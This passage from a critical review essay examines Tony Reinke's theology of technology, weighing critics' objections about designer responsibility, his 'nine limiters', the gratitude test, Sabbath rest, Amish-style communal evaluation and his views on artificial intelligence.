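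Neither point settles whether anyone was right to build the bomb. Christians have to decide that from God's commands, and two who agreed completely about physics and providence could still disagree about it. Christians can also thank God for nuclear fission when it powers a hospital without thanking him for Hiroshima.

### What could be and what should be

Clark thinks Reinke's ethics start too late, after the invention exists. On page 70, Reinke says the true challenge is deciding how people use new possibilities, not which technologies they should make possible. He also finds it hard to imagine a technology that people couldn't use for both good and evil. Clark objects that this puts all the responsibility on users and none on developers. He writes that even if something could exist, "we ought to consider whether it should be".

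Reinke's interview with Crossway gives Clark some support. The interviewer, Matt Tully, asked whether some ways of combining created things are inherently wrong, explicitly setting misuse aside. Reinke answered with the Tower of Babel and the cross, which he called sinful uses of technology. He didn't name anything that people should never make.

Reinke is more careful elsewhere, in another line McMullen quotes from page 70, which says that every technology "comes with certain biases and tendencies". If so, the people who design a technology must share responsibility for its tendencies. In a passage quoted by the book blog Shelf Reflection, Reinke also says that people try to "invent but not overinvent" and must stay alert to the fallout of every technology. This implies that making things is not always innocent. Reinke could therefore accept much of Clark's objection, but he would have to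 give up the idea that ethics is mainly about how technology is used.

Whether a technology has a good use also depends on how broadly one describes it. Tar can seal an ark or a tower. The chemistry of nerve gas overlaps with that of pesticides, and the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for an insecticide. But an artillery shell filled with tabun is much more specific, and its designers have already made most of the moral choice that Reinke leaves to the user. A determined person could perhaps find a harmless use even for a weapon like this. The United States, for example, spent years testing whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas. Such a use would satisfy Reinke's statement about good and evil uses, but it wouldn't excuse someone who built the weapon to destroy a city.

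Clark also complains that Reinke neglects indirect consequences. His example is air conditioning, which let people gather indoors on hot days when they would once have been out on the porch or in the street. Each family used its air conditioner well, but the neighbourhood still changed in a way none had chosen.

### The nine limiters

Reinke also answers people who fear that technology is out of control by arguing that God constrains human inventiveness in nine ways. He told Crossway that his whole book makes this argument, and near its end he writes that the technium "will never escape God's nine limiters". His interviews and the passages reviewers quote clearly explain three of them: natural law, economic failure and cultural division.

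Natural law is the firmest limit. Kevin Kelly also says, in a line the church handout quotes, that matter and energy constrain what the technium can make. No amount of money or genius will produce a perpetual motion machine. The handout adds that chemical properties and the scarcity of materials also restrict inventors. However, people often don't know where the limits are. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but chemists in Berlin split uranium five years later.

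Economic failure is a looser limit. Reinke told the C.S. Lewis Institute that 95 percent of Silicon Valley start-ups fail within five years and that about 97 percent of US patents never make a profit. He gave no source for either figure, and both look too high. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses survive for five years. Silicon Valley start-ups are riskier than most, but their failure rate is probably well below 95 percent. His start-up figure resembles an estimate by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School that more than 95 percent of start-ups fall short of their projected returns. Ghosh estimated that 30 to 40 percent lose all their investors' money.

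The patent figure is harder to test, because owners rarely publish what a patent earns. The PatVal survey of about 9,000 European patents found that owners were using more than half of them, though a patent can be in use without making a profit. Reinke's general point holds even if his figures are too high, since many inventions fail commercially. But the market removes unprofitable products, and harmful products such as cigarettes are often very profitable. Governments also build weapons without expecting a profit.

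Reinke traces cultural division to Babel and says the resulting cultures think so differently that they will help to "restrain us from adopting any one, single technology". One society may welcome facial recognition while another rejects it for fear of government coercion. He saw the same tension in arguments over Covid-19 vaccines and told Crossway it was healthy.

This limiter restrains adoption more than invention, and sometimes it doesn't restrain either. Mobile phones, for example, have spread to almost every culture. Division can also speed up dangerous work. The United States began building an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first, and the Soviet Union then raced to catch up. Reinke describes a similar contest in the same Crossway interview, where he says that China and the United States are each trying to buy as many computer chips as possible because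 their defence systems depend on them.

These three limiters make some inventions impossible, unprofitable or unpopular, but they don't sort inventions by how much harm they do, so a terrible weapon may get past them. The atomic bomb got past all nine limiters, whatever the other six are, and so did every other weapon that people have used. In the passage about the limiters, Reinke predicts that we will overreach and "maim ourselves along the way".

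The limiters show that human power is smaller than it looks, but they are very little help in predicting whether a new pathogen or weapon will kill millions.

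## What technology cannot give, and how Christians should use it

Some inventions get past all nine limiters and work as their makers hoped. Reinke thinks even these will fail anyone who expects salvation from them. He calls human innovation "a wonderful gift but a disappointing god" in a line that Prather quotes in Christianity Today.

### The Gospel of Technology

Reinke calls this misplaced hope the Gospel of Technology and treats it as a complete rival to the Christian story. Clark lists its main features, which can be set against ordinary Christian teaching:

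| | Gospel of Technology | Christian gospel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | People evolved | God made people in his image |
| Obstacle | Anything that limits a person's control over their own life | Sin, which separates people from God |
| Hope | Science and technique | The death and resurrection of Christ |
| End | Enhanced bodies, or minds without bodies | Resurrected bodies in the New Jerusalem |

Christianity and what Reinke calls the Gospel of Technology differ mainly on what holds people back. In a passage that Shelf Reflection quotes, Reinke says the Gospel of Technology has "no fall of man, only impediments to the rise of man". These impediments include a person's body, gender and lifespan, and followers of the Gospel of Technology expect innovation to remove them.

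Reinke treats death as an enemy, not as an engineering problem or "technical glitch", in a passage quoted in Servants of Grace's *God, Technology, and the Christian Life by Tony Reinke*. Medicine can numb or postpone death, but only Christ has defeated it. Transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the body, agree with Christians that death is bad. But if death comes from sin, as Paul says in Romans, someone who lived for a thousand years would still need forgiveness. Reinke quotes a sermon in which Spurgeon makes a similar point, and Terence, host of the book podcast *Reading and Readers*, reads the lines aloud. Spurgeon marvels at engineers who bridge wide gulfs and send messages by electricity, then asks which of them can convert a soul.

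Reinke has a separate objection to transhumanists who hope to upload their minds to a computer. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that they treat consciousness as the real person and the body as baggage. He says Christians can't accept this because baptism, the Lord's Supper and the resurrection all involve the body. This is a strong argument against uploading, but it doesn't apply to a transhumanist who only wants a body that never grows old. Reinke has to answer that person with what he says about sin and trust.

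Few people believe everything in the left-hand column, and some of those beliefs matter less than others. Belief in evolution is a poor sign of misplaced hope. The geneticist Francis Collins, whom Reinke cites but disagrees with about evolution, is a Christian who accepts it, and a creationist could easily put all his hope in his doctors. Reinke thinks most Americans rely on heated homes, hospitals and the army without any theory about it.

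### Chariots and horses

Reinke's main text on misplaced trust is Psalm 20, a prayer for Israel's king before a battle. In verse 7 the people say that some trust in chariots and horses, but they trust in the name of the Lord. Chariots were among the most powerful weapons of the time, and the psalm doesn't forbid using them. Reinke also cites Deuteronomy 8, where Moses follows the promise of iron and copper with a warning not to forget God once Israel is rich.

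These texts help answer Clark's question of when tech optimism becomes sinful. On Reinke's distinction, even very high expectations of a tool aren't sinful in themselves. Someone can expect a new cancer drug to save most of the patients who take it, and thank God for it, without sinning, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Idolatry begins when they feel that they no longer need God because the drug exists.

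Pessimists can make the same mistake. Reinke told Crossway that serious "preppers", who keep 1,000 pounds of dry beans in a bunker, want control and self-security, which he calls the antithesis of faith. They expect the worst from the modern world but trust a bunker, which is also technology by his definition.

The change is harder to spot in practice, because people can stop depending on God without deciding to. In another passage that Terence reads out, ancient sailors made sacrifices before a voyage and thanked the gods in a temple when they got home, until steamships "killed all gratitude in the hearts of sailors". Reinke concludes that safer technology makes people less thankful to God. The sailors are an odd model for Christians, since they thanked pagan gods, probably out of fear. But the example shows how a safer ship could end a habit of prayer without anyone arguing against it.

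Reinke also says that technology has made people "much more vulnerable" than they thought, and gives identity theft and nuclear weapons as examples, according to *Technology in the Light of Providence* (Plasterer, 2024), a report on the C.S. Lewis Institute interview. Nuclear weapons are a good example, but identity theft is a weak one because it hardly offsets how much safer vaccines and clean water have made people.

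Psalm 20 is about what people trust, but the Bible also limits what some people may own. In Deuteronomy 17:16, Moses forbids Israel's future kings to acquire many horses. The rule applies even to a king who sincerely trusts God, which suggests that a good attitude isn't always enough protection. It also gives Christians a reason to refuse some tools before they begin to rely on them.

### The fall of Babylon

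In Revelation 18 an angel announces the fall of Babylon, the great city that opposes God. Merchants weep because nobody will buy their cargoes of gold, silk, wheat and slaves. The musicians and craftsmen fall silent, the millstones stop and the lamps go out. Music and metalworking began with Cain's family in Genesis 4, so the chapter reads like the end of that story.

Reinke sees the Gospel of Technology as a continuation of Babel and Babylon. He quotes the New Testament scholar Bruce Metzger, who took Babylon as a picture of any nation that puts its wealth, military power or technical sophistication above God. This fits Revelation 18, where the charges against Babylon include pride, luxury and murder, but not the use of tools such as millstones.

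Revelation 18:4 is a harder verse for Reinke because a voice from heaven tells God's people to come out of Babylon, which seems to support Christians who want to leave modern society. But the reason given is that they must not share in the city's sins, and people can refuse to do that without moving away. Reinke points out to Crossway that the churches John addresses in Revelation 2 and 3 are in cities. John doesn't tell them to leave. Reinke dedicates his book to Christians who live in expensive tech centres and build churches there.

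McMullen thinks Reinke tries a little too hard to defend cities. According to a review on the blog Dive In, Dig Deep, Reinke believes technology will continue in the New Jerusalem, after the fall of Babylon. Revelation 21:26, where people bring the glory of the nations into that city, may support him, although "glory" could as easily mean treasure or praise as machines.

### Wisdom, repair and rest

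Reinke's practical advice in chapter 6 starts from Job 28. In this poem, miners hang on ropes far underground to bring up gold and sapphires. The poet then asks where anyone can find wisdom, which no one can mine or buy with gold. At the end, God says that wisdom is the fear of the Lord. Reinke comments, in a line Clark quotes, that wisdom is found "in the creator, not in pilfering his creation".

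This is compatible with Isaiah 28, where God teaches a farmer through soil and crops, because the farmer learns what works. The miners in Job already know what works, but they don't understand what their skill is for. So Reinke puts wisdom before skill, and warns that people without wisdom cannot tell whether their inventions help or hurt.

Reinke's shortest guidance is that technology works best when people follow creation's lead and "restore what is broken". Medicine and irrigation are obvious examples. He also leaves room for inventions that restore nothing, such as the aluminium violin his grandfather built, though he disliked its sound. Near the end of the book, he says that once people stop looking to science for salvation, innovation can become a joyful exploration.

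The goal of restoration doesn't separate Christian medicine from transhumanism as clearly as Reinke might like. A transhumanist can say that ageing is damage and that treating it restores the body. Christians also disagree among themselves about what counts as damage and what is an ordinary human limit.

Reinke wants people to accept some limits willingly. He writes that mastering technology "requires self-limitation", and that adopting a device mainly for comfort is a trap that kills worship. His clearest example is the Sabbath, the weekly day of rest. In Crossway's *Why You Need a Sabbath from Your Tech*, adapted from the book, he says people have always felt pressure to work like their machines. Early in 1869 Spurgeon warned his congregation that everyone now "works like a steam-engine", and told them to rest. In 2016 Musk said that ultra-intelligent AI would leave humans so far behind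 that they'd be like house cats. Reinke hears this as a demand to merge with computers or become irrelevant. He answers that people think more slowly than supercomputers because God made them that way, and that their worth doesn't depend on output.

The Sabbath is the most useful part of this guidance because it doesn't rely on people judging their own motives. The command in Exodus 20 covers the whole household, including servants and working animals, so people put down their tools without first having to prove that they are too attached to them. It also protects workers from employers who would keep the machines running.

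Reinke ends the chapter with fourteen ethical convictions. Dive In, Dig Deep reports four of them:

- Christians can respect the gifts of science and of non-Christian innovators.
- They become comfortable with tech minimalism, which means choosing to live with less technology.
- They commit themselves to using innovations in faith.
- They submit their innovations to the wisdom that subverts human power.

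Reinke's call to minimalism may surprise people who know him as a tech optimist, but it has a precedent in Kevin Kelly, whom he describes as an optimist in vision and a minimalist in practice.

### Can I thank God for it?

Reinke offers a test for deciding which innovations to use: "Can I – in good conscience – thank God for an innovation?" (p. 291, quoted in McMullen). He says that what is permissible or forbidden is rooted in gratitude. This resembles 1 Timothy 4:4, where Paul says everything God created is good if people receive it with thanksgiving, though he is writing about marriage and food.

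Reinke told the C.S. Lewis Institute that he needs an air conditioner to live in Phoenix, where summer heat can kill. He can plainly thank God for it, so he passes the test for owning one. The test can also affect how people use air conditioning. An honest landlord would struggle to thank God for his cool office if he left his tenants' broken units unrepaired.

The test helps much less with effects that the owner can't see. Early air conditioners often used chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists had developed as a safer replacement for toxic refrigerants. A family in 1950 could have thanked God for their air conditioner with a clear conscience, unaware that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, a danger Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of in 1974. The test also doesn't help with Clark's example of the street that empties because everyone is cool indoors, since each household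 there can sincerely give thanks.

Gratitude can expose selfish use, but people still need to find out what a device does to others. Reinke tells Christians to watch for the fallout of every technology. They have to do this first, because people can only judge by conscience what they know about.

### Who is responsible for a tool?

Clark objects that Reinke, on page 70, holds users responsible for technology and excuses its makers. Reinke also writes there, in a sentence quoted at The Gospel Coalition, that people often can't tell whether a tool is good or bad until someone uses it "with intent". But he grants on the same page that every technology has its own biases.

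A tool can serve good and evil purposes and still make one much easier than the other. A slot machine would have a good use if a casino gave its takings to a hospital, but its designers built it to keep people playing, and it does that whoever receives the money. If a tool's design can favor one purpose in this way, intent matters at the design stage too, and Reinke has no good reason to begin with the user.

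His own example of the dead sparrows under a wind turbine supports the same point. Nobody meant the turbine to kill birds, so the inquiry he calls for would have to examine the blade shape and site that designers and developers chose. Reinke also quotes the French theorist Paul Virilio, who said that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck, and by that reasoning a shipbuilder ought to provide lifeboats.

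The Bible has a law about this kind of responsibility, though it isn't among Reinke's nine main texts. Deuteronomy 22:8 tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the flat roof, or the household will bear the guilt if someone falls off. The builder is responsible because the danger was easy to foresee, even though he means no harm and the person who falls may have been careless. Reinke could adopt this principle without changing his doctrine of providence.

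Prather, who writes algorithms for a living, says that Reinke's remark that technology doesn't critique itself gave him fresh motivation to think about risks and tell others about them. This suggests that Clark's charge is too strong if it means that Reinke excuses developers, though Reinke gives them little specific guidance.

Clark makes a stronger case about indirect effects. He wishes Reinke had discussed McLuhan and Ivan Illich, and he cites the saying that we shape our tools and then they shape us, which John Culkin wrote in an article about McLuhan. Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that a tool can become so dominant that people can no longer manage without it. Cars, for example, reshape a city until walking is impractical, even for residents who never wanted a car. Reinke's idea of the technium should have led him to Illich, because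 Reinke also thinks people can't easily remove a single technology from the system. But he uses the idea mainly to describe the system and says less about what people lose when they can no longer choose.

### The Amish telephone

As an alternative, Clark recommends the way the Amish evaluate technology. In his account, one member tries a device and reports back, and the community then decides together. This is how some Amish came to keep a telephone in the barn for emergencies but not in the house, where they feared its effect on their life together. Clark also recommends questions from the writer L. M. Sacasas, such as which practices a technology will displace.

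Reinke puts more weight on the individual. Wootten, in *“God, Technology, and the Christian Life” by Tony Reinke*, quotes him as saying that God calls "each of his children" to make faith-based decisions about technology. A person also applies the gratitude test alone. Reinke would have another reservation about the Amish, since one of his twelve myths is that a Christian's flourishing depends on adopting or rejecting the technium. But Clark wants Christians to decide together what a good life looks like and then see whether a device fits, and he doesn't recommend refusal as a route to holiness.

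A group can notice things that its members miss, such as neighbours visiting less often after one family gets a telephone. But communal testing can miss effects that appear only after nearly everyone has adopted a device, when it is hard to go back. One air conditioner on a street won't empty the porches, and one teenager with a smartphone won't change how a whole class makes friends. The Amish can also enforce their decisions, while an ordinary city church has no say over what most of its neighbours buy.

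Families are a more realistic place for most Christians to try this. Reinke and his wife banned smartphones from the dinner table and used a router that cut off their children's devices after a set time. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that such controls only give parents time to offer their children a moral and vocational vision more attractive than what is online. These are shared rules with a shared purpose, so he is closer to Clark at home than his book suggests.

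### Artificial intelligence

In his January 2022 interview with Crossway, Reinke said AI was not necessarily different in kind from earlier technology, because it grew from earlier branches of the same "tech tree". He said AI had already arrived in the sense of powerful computers that find patterns in data and act on them, as in self-driving cars and missile defence. He also used the term for the singularity, which he defined as the moment when computers awaken into a single consciousness with a creativity of their own. He called this science fiction and, citing Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, said there had been no real progress towards it.

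Reinke's two categories don't cover the AI systems that followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI systems can now write essays, hold conversations and do much of a programmer's work. He had joked that after the singularity AI would host the podcasts and answer the questions. In 2024 Google's NotebookLM began to generate podcast-style conversations between two artificial hosts, without anyone having shown that it was conscious. Reinke had tied general ability to consciousness, and his prediction about ability now looks wrong. This progress doesn't settle whether a machine could ever be aware of anything. He was more cautious in the book's first chapter, where he wrote that computers were inching towards "autonomous intelligence" and might one day improve themselves.

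In a C.S. Lewis Institute interview recorded in November 2023, Reinke said he expected AI to be useful in medicine, law, defence and personal productivity. But he also said that the whole technology was built from a transhumanist worldview, in which people are only their thoughts and would do well to think faster. That description fits some of AI's best-known backers better than it fits software for finding tumours. It is also hard to reconcile with his reading of Genesis 4, in which God gives good industries through Cain's rebellious family. On that reading, the bad motives of its makers don't spoil metalworking, so they shouldn't spoil AI. Reinke can still fairly warn users not to absorb the view of human beings held by AI's makers.

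His more practical worry was about Christian chatbots. He had spoken to companies building AI to answer spiritual questions, and thought they misunderstood how Christians grow. Even if every answer were correct, a chatbot would give it at once, whereas in his experience God works at an "agricultural pace", through long seasons that include pain and unanswered questions.

Other Christians have since applied the book's ideas to AI. Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay from an evangelical theology site, cites Reinke and quotes Isaiah 54:16 in support of God's providence over innovation. The essay treats AI as a tool, a trainee and a temptation. The idea of a trainee does not fit easily with Reinke's definition of technology as amplified human power, because a system that drafts a whole sermon does the preacher's work as well as extending it. The essay warns pastors and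 parents not to hand over roles that God gave to people, and users not to blame the machine for what they asked it to make. It bases its claim that AI will never have a soul on Genesis, not on any limit to what machines can do.

Christ Over All also goes further than Reinke on the responsibility of makers. It warns that organisations will be tempted to build their own biases into the systems they train, and that flawed training data will pass on human error and sin. Users may be unable to detect either problem.
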